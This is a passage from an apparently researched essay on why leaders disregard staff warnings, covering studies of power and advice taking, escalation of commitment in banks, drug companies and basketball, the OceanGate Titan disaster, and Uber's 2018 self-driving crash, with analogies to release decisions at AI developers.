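| Experiment | Participants | High power | Neutral | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, coins in jars | 254 adults | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
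| See and colleagues, university tuition fees | 126 students | 0.19 | not tested | 0.25 |
| Tost and colleagues, coins in jars | 132 students | 0.14 | not tested | 0.63 |

In the coin experiment by See and colleagues, the adviser's figures were the correct answers, rounded to the nearest dollar. People who had written about power moved their estimates less than a fifth of the way towards those figures. They were also more confident in their first estimates than the other groups were, although those estimates were no more accurate. After allowing for other factors, power accounted for about 5% of the variation in advice taking between the high-power and low-power groups.

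The tuition experiment used real advice of varying quality. The powerful group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group, but this difference could be due to chance.

See and colleagues also studied real workplaces. They asked 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still working full-time, to rate their own power at work. Coworkers rated how much each person took advice. People who reported more power took slightly less advice (a standardised coefficient of −0.12, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Coworkers gave much better leadership ratings to people who took advice. The participants' average age was 28, so probably few of them were running a company.

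Tost and colleagues found that powerful people were no more likely to heed experts than novices. In the experiment in the table, some advisers had completed ten practice rounds with feedback. The high-power group completely ignored these advisers in 76% of their judgements, compared with 9% in the low-power group. In another experiment, with 199 students, the advisers had supposedly performed in the top 5%. The high-power group ignored them 56% of the time, and the low-power group 7%.

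Tost and colleagues attribute this to competition. An expert adviser threatens a powerful person's standing, and the powerful person responds by trying to prove the expert wrong. In a fourth experiment, powerful people who felt cooperative towards their advisers did give experts' advice more weight than novices', which fits the experiments on partners and opponents. At an AI developer, hiring more distinguished testers would therefore do little good if the chief executive saw their advice as a challenge.

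These results warrant caution. Journals have retracted several other papers by one of the three researchers, Francesca Gino, after allegations of data falsification, which she denies. A group of her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a website that collects, but does not vet, information on where the data in all her joint papers came from. This does not show a problem with the experiments on power. But the gap between high and low power in the table is more than five times as large in the three researchers' experiment as in either of See and colleagues', so the smaller estimates are safer to rely on.

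Even the smaller effects may not fully apply to a chief executive. Writing a few sentences about a past experience of power only weakly resembles running a company for ten years, and students have little reason to care about the coins in a jar.

Managers can also be unreceptive because they lack confidence. Fast, Burris and Bartel reported in 2014 that managers who felt unsure of their competence discouraged employees from speaking up. An executive who is too confident in a model to think a warning matters could also be unwelcoming because of insecurity as a manager.

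### Why staff keep quiet

Staff sometimes withhold warnings, so leaders can't act on them. Some of the auditors in the interviews that gave rise to the term "deaf effect" also admitted to the "mum effect", meaning that they had kept bad news to themselves. One junior auditor thought that he would end his career if he told an executive vice president to cancel a project that the executive had championed for years.

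Staff seem to be less candid with powerful leaders. Carrier Management, a trade magazine for insurers, summarises a 2014 review of 14 studies of status reporting on software projects. The more powerful the project leader seemed, the less inclined subordinates were to report accurately. Companies often put a senior executive in charge of an important project to help it get resources. So reporting could suffer most on the project that the boss cares about most, which at a frontier developer is often the next flagship model.

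In a role-playing experiment reported in *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*, Park and Keil (2009) found that a company's structures and policies, its managers' behaviour, and demographic differences between staff and top managers all contributed to a climate of silence in the workplace. People in such a climate were less willing to report a troubled project.

Leaders' disregard for warnings and employees' silence can reinforce each other. An employee who speaks up spends time, loses goodwill and may lose a promotion, so doing it is worthwhile only if somebody might act on the warning. Each time a leader ignores a warning, colleagues have less reason to give another. The leader then hears less bad news and may conclude that less is going wrong.

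Suppose ten testers notice the same serious flaw, and eight of them warn the leader. After the leader has dismissed a few such warnings, all ten notice the next flaw but only two report it. A leader who still believes that staff speak freely will take those two for a small minority and find them easier to dismiss. The Dutch manager who sent his auditor away because nobody else had reported a problem was reasoning this way.

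Closer scrutiny can lead staff to misreport more. Carrier Management describes state government projects in which staff tried to thwart auditors' questions. The auditors decided the staff were incompetent or deceptive and scrutinized them more closely, and the staff then became more defensive and misreported more.

### From late software to dangerous models

None of these studies involved an AI developer. Most of the warnings concerned software that was late, over budget or unlikely to work, and such failures usually become visible eventually. A senior executive who doubts the auditor can look at the missed deadlines. A dangerous ability in an AI model may become apparent only after release, or never, so an executive settling a dispute between testers and a project leader has less evidence.

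Safety staff have an advantage over some of the messengers in the experiments because warning people is their job. Their reports should therefore seem more relevant, judging by Cuellar's evidence. An engineer on another team who reports the same danger lacks this advantage and may be taken less seriously.

The internal auditors whom Sarens and Nuijten interviewed all worked outside the authority of the manager they were warning, and could appeal to somebody above that manager. Safety staff at AI developers may lack this protection. They often work, directly or indirectly, for the executive who wants to release the model. If that executive is the chief executive, only the directors rank higher inside the company, and a tester may never have met them. This suggests that safety staff would stay silent more often than the Dutch auditors and win fewer appeals.

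Some warnings are mistaken. Sarens and Nuijten say their cases do not include auditors who turned out to be poorly informed, or projects that succeeded after the manager disregarded the auditor's advice. Cuellar's definition of the deaf effect also excludes mistaken warnings, because it assumes that the course of action is failing.

Even a good warning system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and testers warn about 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, they will correctly warn about 9 and wrongly warn about 18. A leader who dismissed all 27 warnings would be right two-thirds of the time and could fairly say that the testers often raise false alarms. But each warning would still mean a one-in-three chance of a dangerous flaw, which could easily justify a delay.

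The testers could improve their reputation by warning only when they were nearly certain, but they would then fail to flag more of the dangerous models. Leaders who judge credibility by counting false alarms will pressure safety staff to withhold less certain warnings. It would be fairer to judge whether the warnings were reasonable given the evidence at the time and the harm a missed flaw could do.

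Whether leaders ignored a warning likewise depends on how they responded to it, not on the outcome. A leader who refuses to meet the tester, leaves a report unanswered or keeps it from the board has ignored the warning, even if the model turns out to be safe. A leader who reads the report, answers its main argument and releases the model anyway has considered the warning, and may be right or wrong to go ahead.

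## Field data on leaders who keep or drop their own projects

Company records show how leaders behave when real money and careers are at risk, although they lack the random assignment of the experiments. In *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, Camerer and Weber (1998) counted only four field studies that had found escalation across many cases. These studies covered bank loans, staff appraisals, small businesses and basketball players.

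Camerer and Weber thought that differences of opinion could explain all of these results except perhaps the basketball ones, which they tested again. As in the experiments on preferences, people may stick with a choice simply because they had a higher opinion of it to begin with. In Schoorman's 1988 appraisal study, supervisors' ratings of employees depended partly on whether the supervisors had hired them. The supervisors may have been protecting their reputation for picking good people, or they may have kept the good opinion that led them to hire those employees.

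### When the leader changes

If leaders hold on to bad projects to defend their own choices, their successors should let go of those projects sooner. Bank loans are a good test of this because banks regularly estimate their future loan losses. A bank first sets money aside against likely losses (a provision) and later removes a hopeless loan from its books (a write-off). Both steps amount to admitting that someone at the bank made a bad lending decision.

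*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted both provisions for bad loans and write-offs, as we would expect if new managers were more willing to admit to bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which counts against the idea that banks were dismissing managers over losses they had already reported.

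But directors often learn that loans are going bad before the losses reach the accounts. If they respond by replacing the chief executive, the losses will surface under the successor. Turnover then precedes the losses in the data, even though the bad loans caused it. Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017), in *Credit and Punishment*, traced the careers of nearly 1,500 corporate bankers between 1994 and 2014 and found that a banker was more likely to leave after a borrower defaulted, went bankrupt or had its credit rating cut. Most of these bankers were presumably far below chief executive, but the result shows that bad loans can push bankers out.

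Mandatory retirements avoid part of this problem, because the chief executive leaves at a fixed age whether the loans are good or bad. In *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, Sarkar studied such retirements at Indian banks. The new chief executives still set aside more for future bad loans, and they also cut lending. Share prices then fell.

Sarkar found that evergreening, in which bankers keep a failing loan alive by lending the borrower the money to repay it, could not explain the results. Evergreening is one of the closest things in banking to escalation, so this finding weakens the apparent support for Staw's idea. A newcomer may instead be more cautious because they know less about the borrowers.

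Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firms Investment Decisions*, studied companies that had recently bought other businesses. Around a change of management, a company was more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. The probability rose by about the same amount whether the old chief executive resigned or apparently retired at 65. Boards that want a new strategy can force a resignation, but they don't control when a chief executive turns 65, so their dissatisfaction is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the increase.

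New chief executives also cut back on much more than their predecessors' mistakes. Pan, Wang and Weisbach report in *CEO Investment Cycles* that firms tend to shed assets early in a chief executive's tenure and invest more later. The investment rate is roughly 6 to 8 percentage points lower in the first three years than in the rest of the tenure. The pattern appears both after firings and after departures unrelated to performance. So a new leader who sells a failed acquisition may be selling many other assets too.

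When a project ends after a change of leader, it is hard to tell why, because too many things change at once. A new leader has no earlier decision to defend, but may also hold a different opinion of the project or know less about it. The board may have appointed them to cut costs. A new leader also benefits from reporting losses early, since the predecessor gets the blame and later profits look better by comparison. Each of these would make a project more likely to end soon after the change.

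A retirement age determines when the old leader leaves, but the board still picks the successor. Directors who dislike an expensive project can wait for the retirement and then appoint someone who dislikes it too. To isolate the effect of a new leader being free from blame for the project, a company would have to choose its chief executive at random from candidates with the same view of the project, and give whoever is chosen the same instructions it would have given the other candidates. Only laboratory experiments come close to this.

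### Founders and buyers

In a 1993 study, McCarthy, Schoorman and Cooper compared entrepreneurs who had started their businesses with others who had bought theirs. The founders invested more, according to Camerer and Weber's summary. The comparison resembles the laboratory one between choosers and inheritors, but the two groups differ less clearly, because the buyers had also chosen their businesses and paid for them, and so had a decision to defend.

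Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that founders headed 11% of the largest public companies in the United States, and that these companies spent more on research and development and on capital projects than companies led by chief executives who were not founders. Founders may just be keener on investing, so to show escalation, researchers would need to find that the spending gap widens after bad news.

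The founder study is still hard to explain with agency theory. Camerer and Weber point out that the theory predicts less escalation when managers own the firm, because they are wasting their own money. If founders do escalate more, optimism or attachment is a better explanation than fear for their careers. Founders still run several AI developers, and giving them larger shareholdings would do little to correct overly optimistic estimates.

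### Drug companies with little else to sell

Drug companies, like AI developers, must decide at several stages whether to continue a project. Phase I trials usually involve fewer than 30 patients and test whether a drug is safe. Phase II trials involve up to a few hundred patients and also test whether it works. Phase III trials can involve thousands and cost several times as much.

In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that public companies had begun testing. They compared mature companies, which had products on the market and many drugs in development, with early-stage companies, which had no products on the market and often only one drug in trials. Stopping that one drug could mean closing the company or starting again.

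Their model is short. Let q be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial and A what the drug is worth if the company stops now. The company should continue if

q × X − I ≥ A

A manager who gets a private benefit b from keeping the project going will continue if

q × X − I + b ≥ A

Suppose X is $200m, I is $20m and A is zero. The company should continue if the drug has at least a 10% chance of success. A manager for whom b is worth $10m will continue even at 5%. This predicts that early-stage companies will take more drugs into Phase II and see more of them fail there. The effect should be strongest in companies with plenty of cash, because other companies have to persuade investors to pay for the trial.

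The results fit. In the table, an early-stage company has little cash if it held less than $30m.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, little cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, entered Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Tumours shrank in 12% of patients in the mature companies' Phase II trials, compared with 6% for all early-stage companies and 4% for early-stage companies with more cash. Among the drugs that reached Phase II within two years, regulators approved 28.6% of the mature companies' drugs and 8.5% of the others.

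Guedj and Scharfstein cite an average cost of $23.5m for a Phase II trial at large companies. At that price, the early-stage companies with more cash would have spent about $730m on Phase II trials for each drug that reached Phase III, and the mature companies about $67m. Small companies may run cheaper trials, and a second success would have halved the $730m figure, but a gap would remain even after large corrections.

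Guedj and Scharfstein found little support for the idea that early-stage companies were gambling sensibly on drugs that would be worth more if they worked. These companies' drugs were no more novel on average than those of mature companies, and allowing for market size made no difference. The few that reached the market also sold less. First-year sales averaged $12.7m for seven drugs from early-stage companies, compared with $99.7m for 17 drugs from mature companies.

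Other researchers had suggested that large companies do better in Phase II because they have learned how to run trials. That would explain why small companies' trials fail more often, but not why small companies are more eager to start them. Commercial choices may explain part of the difference. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that companies choose which compounds to test partly by how profitable they expect the market to be. A mature company may therefore drop a drug that works. But this doesn't explain why tumours responded less often to the small companies' drugs.

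The data cannot separate self-interest from honest optimism, because a manager who wants to keep their job would make the same decision as one who sincerely believes in a weak drug. Guedj and Scharfstein note that b in their model could also stand for a manager's exaggerated hopes.

Outside partners did not seem to help either. Nearly two-thirds of the early-stage companies' drugs were developed in some form of alliance, typically with a large pharmaceutical company that paid for development in return for the right to sell the drug. These drugs went on to Phase II about as often as those that small companies were developing alone.

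By analogy, a frontier developer that depends on its next flagship model and has just raised a lot of money would find it harder to stop a project than a technology company with many other products would. The drug study is probably the best field evidence that a leader's stake matters, although it compares kinds of company and doesn't measure any individual's stake. It also suggests that a commercial partner would be a poor substitute for someone with the power to say no.

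### Basketball teams and their early picks

In most companies, people can argue for years about whether a project is failing, but basketball teams get statistics on every player after every game. Teams in the NBA, the main North American league, take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. Choosing a player early uses up a valuable turn and usually means paying a higher salary, but once the season starts, a team that wants to win should use whoever plays best.

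Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, found that teams gave early draft picks more playing time and kept them longer than their performance, injuries and position could explain. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, reported the original estimate as about 23 extra minutes for each earlier place in the draft in a player's second season, falling to 14 in the fifth. At that rate, the first pick would play about 640 more minutes in his second season than an equally good player picked 29th. Few NBA players play 3,000 minutes in a season.

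Camerer and Weber expected this effect to disappear under closer inspection. The worst teams tend to pick first, so their early picks may play a lot because the substitutes are poor. Draft position may also reflect talent that last season's statistics miss. Using data on 229 players from later drafts, they first predicted each player's performance from his record, his draft position and other factors, including the quality of his substitutes. They then tested whether an early pick still got more minutes than his predicted performance justified.

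The effect still appeared, but it was about half the original size. It fell from 14 minutes of playing time per draft place in the second season to 2 in the fifth, and after the third season it could easily have been due to chance. Teams may have taken a few years to notice that they had been too optimistic, without feeling any need to defend the pick.

If teams favor early picks to justify having drafted them, an early pick's advantage should shrink when he is traded, because his new team didn't draft him. Camerer and Weber found no clear sign that it shrank. This fits a shared belief in the player's talent better than it fits self-justification, although the new team could also have been justifying its decision to trade for him.

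Leeds and colleagues made a narrower comparison, using 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005. First-round picks received guaranteed three-year contracts, while second-round picks usually had cheaper contracts that often carried no guarantee. The last player picked in the first round and the first picked in the second should be about equally good, but the first-round pick's team has committed much more money to him. Teams did not play first-round picks more, which they would have done if sunk costs mattered, and the few statistically significant differences went the other way.

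Comparing players on either side of the boundary deals well with differences in talent, but it could miss a preference that fades gradually from the first pick to the last. The sample also left out players who never reached 500 minutes in a season, so the second-round picks who remained were probably better than most second-round picks. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes more recent research that again found a small effect, with the higher-paid of two equally good players getting slightly more time on court. However, a high salary may reflect qualities that statistics miss.

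Escalation is likely to be harder to find in basketball than in many other settings. The general manager usually leads the choice of players and the coach decides who plays, so the coach may have no choice of his or her own to defend. Bad performances are also hard to explain away. A chief executive who both approved a model and decides whether to release it, with only ambiguous test results to go on, could escalate more easily. The effect at an AI developer could therefore be larger than in the basketball data, but those data do show how easily a large effect can shrink once researchers allow for other explanations.

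### How often software projects escalate

Keil and colleagues surveyed auditors and estimated that 30% to 40% of information systems projects escalate. Projects that escalated did significantly worse on implementation, budget and schedule than those that didn't. But the auditors judged both whether a project had escalated and how it turned out, and someone who knows that a project ended badly may find the decision to continue less reasonable than it was at the time.

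Camerer and Weber use the film *Titanic*, with partly invented figures, to show how a sound decision to continue can look like escalation. A studio budgets $150m for a film and expects it to earn $200m. Partway through, the studio has spent $200m and needs another $85m to finish. An unfinished film earns nothing, so the studio should spend the $85m to earn $200m. It will still lose $85m overall because its original forecast was wrong. An auditor would see a project that nearly doubled its budget, continued after bad news and lost money. Some of the auditors' escalated projects may have been like this, so the 30% to 40% figure is a better guide to how often projects look as if they should have stopped than to how often a leader's stake kept them going.

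### Losses to the firm and harm to others

None of these studies measured how leaders respond to safety warnings. The bad news was mainly about the organisation's own losses, as in most of the experiments.

The drug study comes closest to addressing safety warnings, because Phase I trials test for safety. Guedj and Scharfstein included the share of patients who had a toxic reaction in their calculations and found no statistically clear link between that share and whether a company went on to Phase II. This is limited evidence, because doctors accept severe side effects in cancer treatment. The researchers were also interested in weak drugs, so they did not examine whether small companies paid less attention to toxicity than large ones.

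A new leader would also face different incentives with a dangerous AI model that sells well. A new bank executive who writes off a predecessor's loans takes the loss early and can expect better results later. A new chief executive who withholds a profitable model gives up revenue that would have counted toward their own results, so they would have less reason to admit that the model was a mistake, even though they might be freer to do so.

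## Project champions and the OceanGate submersible

Many new products survive only because someone inside the firm fights for them. Management researchers use the term project champion for someone who promotes a new project with conviction and at personal risk. Donald Schön used the term in *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (Harvard Business Review, 1963), which examined why inventors struggled to sell new products to the US military. He thought a radical idea needed a champion to survive in an organisation that resisted it.

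Managers often favour an established product over a new one, even if the new one would do better in the end, because the established product already has customers, a budget and a department that depends on it. Champions make up for a new product's disadvantage by nurturing the project beyond their official duties, as *Promotors and Champions of Innovation* describes, and by staking their reputation on it. Colleagues who can't judge the technology can at least see that someone who understands it is willing to risk embarrassment over it.

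### What champions do for a project

In 1990 Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins compared 25 champions of new technology with 25 similar people who were not champions. The champions took more risks and were more innovative. They also tried to influence others more often and with a wider range of tactics, and they were more likely to lead by inspiring people.

This persistence seems to attract resources. Rutten, Doree and Halman (2019), in *Towards a deeper understanding of how champions influence the allocation of resources*, set out to explain earlier findings that firms are more likely to give a project resources if it has a champion. But Markham (2000), in *Corporate Championing and Antagonism as Forms of Political Behavior*, found that champions protected their projects from termination and were just as likely to support projects that performed badly as ones that performed well.

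A champion might still improve a weak project after taking it on, but the finding suggests that a firm can learn little from a champion's support about whether a project deserves to continue. Markham also studied antagonists, people who opposed projects in a friendly way, and found that they had no apparent effect on projects' resources or terminations. Antagonists seemed to appear in response to champions, so they may have been opposing the projects that were hardest to stop.

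Researchers know less about the harm champions do. Eckhardt and Wagner reviewed 85 articles on innovation champions and noted a lack of research on champions' negative characteristics.

### Shared belief and the exit champion

A champion's conviction can spread until no senior person doubts the project. The electronics company RCA built a prototype of its SelectaVision videodisc player in 1970, when some experts already considered the technology obsolete. Within seven years, every competitor had abandoned videodisc research, but RCA continued and eventually launched the product, which got a lukewarm response, as Royer recounts in *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill*.

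Royer (2003) studied failed projects and concluded that the cause was managers' shared, fervent belief that the project would succeed, rather than incompetence or bureaucracy. The belief usually began with a champion and spread through the organisation, often to the top, growing stronger at each step. Each manager could take the others' confidence as evidence, although much of it came from the champion.

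Her remedy is a second kind of champion, an “exit champion”, who questions the shared belief, demands hard evidence that the project can work, and argues for ending it if the evidence isn't there. One version of the article is titled *Your Initiative Needs an “Exit Champion”*.

Such a person needs enough credibility that colleagues can't dismiss the objection as ignorance or jealousy. They also need evidence, which in practice requires access to the data and the power to order tests. Finally, they need a mandate that makes questioning the project part of their job and requires someone to respond. Markham's antagonists may have had little effect because they lacked such a mandate.

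### Why conviction is hard to judge

The same conviction leads project champions to override both unfounded doubts and sound warnings. In either case, experts say the project won't work, and people learn only later whether the experts were right. A champion who has already proved experts wrong has some reason to expect to do it again.

A firm that makes ordinary products can profit from project champions even if they can't tell good projects from bad ones. Suppose champions save ten projects from cancellation, five good and five bad. If each good project earns $50m and each bad one loses $10m, the firm gains $200m. But if one of the bad projects also causes $1bn of harm to people outside the firm, the overall result is a loss of $800m.

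More testing helps, but someone has to decide when to stop. OceanGate's former engineering director, Tony Nissen, made this point when investigators asked whether pressure had compromised safety. According to AP's *‘All good here’ Was One Of The Final Texts Sent From The Doomed Titan Submersible*, he first said no, then called it a difficult question, because with infinite time and money "you could do infinite testing".

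### The founder's stake in Titan

OceanGate, a small American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded on the way down and killed all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) draws on company records, public hearings with 26 witnesses, and Rush's recording of his argument with the man who warned him.

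Rush had an unusually large personal stake in the project. He was also chief pilot, a primary investor and secretary of the board, and he controlled the engineering decisions. Between June 2022 and May 2023 he advanced the company $1.85m. He had publicly promised the trips and told a television interviewer that he would like to be remembered as an innovator.

His project was a gamble on a new design. Deep-diving submersibles have traditionally had spherical hulls, which hold few people. Titan's hull was a carbon fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends, with room for five. Passengers paid $105,129 each at first, then $250,000, and OceanGate spent the money on operations as soon as it arrived, so it could not easily give refunds. Like the small drug companies with one product in trials, OceanGate had few alternatives if its project failed.

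### Warnings about the first hull

OceanGate built two hulls for Titan. The best-known warnings concerned the first, which never carried passengers to the Titanic.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, was an experienced submersible pilot whose job was to keep crews and clients safe. On 18 January 2018 he submitted an inspection report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He wrote that nobody should use the submersible in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them. In a two-hour meeting with Rush and other senior staff the next day, he argued for more testing of the hull. OceanGate fired him four days later.

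Rush did not dispute Lochridge's credibility. He told the meeting that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for exactly this attention to detail and safety, but that the two of them now had opposite ideas of the right approach. In the terms of the Dutch audit study, Rush heard the warning and overruled it. Lochridge had credibility and some evidence, but Rush could end his mandate at any time. Lochridge complained to a federal workplace regulator, which never began an investigation, and OceanGate sued him. Fortune (2024) quotes emails in which he told colleagues he feared that Rush would kill himself and others in trying to boost his ego.

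More than 20 submersible professionals outside OceanGate signed a letter, drafted in March 2018, urging Rush to follow established industry practice. The Marine Technology Society decided that sending it would break its rules, but Rush received a copy and called the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain.

In April 2019 the owner of another submersible joined Rush on a test dive and heard cracks like gunshots from one part of the hull. He emailed Rush that the noises suggested a local flaw that was getting worse, and asked how many more dives Rush planned and what results would make him stop. In the reply that the Coast Guard quotes, Rush said he was planning up to five more dives to collect data but did not say what results would make him stop.

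That spring the engineering director had more success. He had attended the meeting about Lochridge's report, and the Coast Guard describes him as often hostile to Lochridge's concerns. But he refused to approve the 2019 Titanic expedition after the hull flexed too much and its sensors raised alarms. Rush scheduled more test dives instead. In May a pilot using a flashlight found a crack more than a metre long in the hull. Rush wanted to grind it out, repair the hull and dive again within three weeks, but senior engineers objected. OceanGate retired the hull after further tests.

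For a while, the engineering director was an effective exit champion. He understood the hull, he had sensor data, and Rush had asked for his approval, so his refusal counted. Rush then fired him too. The account of how he stopped the expedition is largely his own, and the crack might have stopped it anyway. OceanGate also had trouble with its support ship, which was the only reason it gave customers for the cancellation.

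Rush did sometimes change course. He cancelled the 2018 expedition, sent the first hull to 4,000 metres without a crew before anyone took it deep, and paid for a replacement. Replacing the hull counts as redirecting the project under the wider definition used by Keil and colleagues. But Rush kept the carbon fibre design and got rid of the people who had questioned it.

### A board that rarely objected

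OceanGate's directors, of whom there were six at the time of the accident, had the formal power to stop Rush, but he controlled most of the information they received. A retired Coast Guard admiral who had joined in 2013 told investigators that he had no expertise in marine safety regulation, although OceanGate had advertised his regulatory knowledge. He could not remember any director disagreeing with a plan at a meeting. He called Rush a pioneer and, even after the accident, a hero.

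That sounds like the shared belief Royer described, though the directors may also have known too little to object. According to a former engineering director, one of them was responsible for the hardware of the hull's monitoring system, so the board's technical knowledge came partly from someone involved in the project.

At least some board members did learn of the crack. The engineering director testified that Rush told him two of them had said OceanGate should have known the hull was compromised and that someone had to take responsibility. Rush told him that he would not be the one to take it. If this account is right, board members demanded accountability and the company dismissed the person who had refused to approve the hull.

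### The second hull and the fatal dive

The second hull made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before OceanGate took passengers towards the Titanic at about 3,800 metres. Over the next two seasons, the hull reached that depth and returned 13 times.

Rush's 13 safe dives were poor evidence that Lochridge and the other critics had been wrong. If each dive had a 5% chance of killing everyone aboard, there would still be a 51% chance of completing 13 without an accident (0.95^13). At a 10% risk, the chance would be about one in four. These calculations assume that the risk stays the same, but every deep dive may weaken a carbon fibre hull. OceanGate also overstated its experience by including the first hull's dives in the total it gave to passengers.

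In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as Titan came up from its 80th dive. A contractor raised this and other concerns with an OceanGate director, who told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset". The company sent her home before her contract ended.

After that dive, the hull's strain readings changed, but OceanGate hid the change by plotting strain against time instead of depth. The National Transportation Safety Board (2025), the US transport accident investigator, also criticised the company's analysis of the monitoring data. Seeing in the dive log that the hull had become noisier didn't require advanced engineering. Rush had said that noise from a hull that had previously gone quiet would give ample warning of danger. This was in effect a stopping rule, but OceanGate continued the dives after the hull met its condition.

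It is less clear how well Rush understood this second set of warnings. The Coast Guard found that he knew of the unusual readings and possible damage, but also wrote that the company may have misunderstood, ignored or failed to review the readings. The case that Rush deliberately overrode a specific warning is therefore stronger for the first hull than for the one that imploded.

By 2023 fewer people at OceanGate could have objected to an expedition. The engineering director had refused to approve the one in 2019. A later director left in early 2023 because he thought the company was compromising safety too much, and Rush did not replace him. The Coast Guard concluded that Rush left the post vacant to make sure that year's expedition went ahead. Lack of money could also explain the vacancy, since OceanGate was asking employees to go without pay for a time.

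The shortage of money also affected the hull. Titan spent most of the winter uncovered in a Canadian parking lot, although the storage company had quoted $1,750 for a cover. OceanGate then hired a cheaper ship that had to tow the submersible, which made it nearly impossible to inspect the hull properly at sea. On 18 June, Titan lost contact at a depth of about 3,350 metres, and the ship's crew heard a bang two seconds after the implosion.

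### Sincere belief and other explanations

Rush would hardly have piloted Titan himself if he had thought it likely to implode. In December 2018 he took the first hull down to 3,939 metres alone. According to BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said*, he said in the meeting with Lochridge that he had no desire to die and that this was "one of the safest things I will ever do". He added that everything he had done on the project had involved people telling him it wouldn't work.

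Unlike the leader in the opening worked example, Rush risked his own life, so he bore about as large a share of the harm as anyone could. If he was sincere, his mistake was underestimating the danger, and giving him more to lose from an accident would not have helped.

Although Rush was sincere about the danger, he was not honest about the evidence. OceanGate hid the crack from customers and exaggerated the second hull's track record. Rush may have believed that the submersible was safe and that others would misinterpret evidence to the contrary. A leader who believes this can hide bad news without feeling that he is putting anyone at risk.

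Financial pressure is the main rival explanation for Rush's decisions. He told Lochridge that he could think of 50 reasons to call the project off and fail as a company. In July 2021, when Titan had trouble releasing its weights near the wreck, the mission director repeatedly ordered the release of the whole weight tray. Rush refused because there was no spare and losing it could disrupt later trips. He planned instead to wait on the sea floor for up to 24 hours until a backup mechanism released the emergency weights. Financial pressure probably encouraged such choices, but it can't easily explain why he took the same risk himself unless he also thought it was small.

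The Coast Guard blames overconfidence as well as financial and operational pressure, but its investigators knew the outcome, many witnesses had reason to stress that they had warned Rush, and he could not reply. No successor inherited Titan and faced the same warnings, so the case can't show how much Rush's responsibility for the original design affected his decisions. It does show that a leader can hear repeated, specific warnings and still carry on, even when he shares the danger with his passengers.

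### How far AI leaders fit the description

Nobody seems to have studied the heads of AI developers as project champions, so the comparison is an inference. Most research on champions concerns people who have to win support from senior managers. *Raising Radicals*, a 1994 paper by Diana Day, also describes champions at the top of the firm, who tend to appear when a venture is expensive and visible and takes the firm in a new strategic direction. Frontier AI models fit that description well, and their developers' leaders raise money partly because their conviction persuades investors.

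A chief executive can be a more dangerous champion than a middle manager, because a middle manager has to persuade someone who can say no and who may ask for evidence. A chief executive may control the budget, the release decision and the careers of the people testing the product, as Rush did.

Large AI developers differ from OceanGate in other ways. They have many more staff, several products and teams of testers, so a single delay is less likely to end the company. Testers can also run a model thousands of times without the danger of a crewed dive. But the head of an AI company doesn't usually face the immediate personal danger that Rush did, and a harmful model could hurt people who never agreed to take part.

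The sharpest difference from OceanGate is that some AI leaders have publicly warned about their own technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of human extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. A leader who has said this can delay a model without seeming to abandon a lifelong belief, and might even gain respect for the delay. But such a leader can also believe that their own company is the most likely to handle AI safely. They may then treat a warning from staff as a reason to add a safeguard and hurry on, because stopping would leave AI development to people they trust less.

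## Warnings before releases at Uber, Google, OpenAI and Meta

Outsiders know far less about how technology companies building AI have handled warnings than the Coast Guard learned about OceanGate. Most of the evidence is leaked documents and interviews with unnamed employees, and the companies usually dispute part of the account. An email that anyone can read deserves more trust than an anonymous recollection, so it matters which kind of evidence supports each part of a case.

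### Uber's self-driving cars, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five days earlier, a manager named Robbie Miller had warned Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber's self-driving unit, and six other executives and lawyers in an email that the cars were dangerous. The Information published the email that December.

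Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He blamed both the technology and the operators, who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he also wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, that one had driven along a sidewalk, and that senior managers left incident logs unread for days or weeks. Miller wanted Uber to cut its fleet by up to 85%, stop tests after every accident and put a second operator back in each car.

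Miller's warning was specific, and he sent it to the person who could act on it. It is less clear whether it arrived in time, since he sent it on a Tuesday and the crash happened that Sunday. According to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*, a colleague said that none of the recipients replied and that Miller resigned three days after sending it. Uber declined to comment on the email. Meyhofer may have meant to deal with it the following week, but a pause needed little preparation, since Uber stopped testing at all its sites the day after the crash.

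Miller later worked for Anthony Levandowski, a former head of the unit whom Uber had fired, so he may have had reasons to criticise the company. But he wrote the email before the crash, and the official investigation supports much of it.

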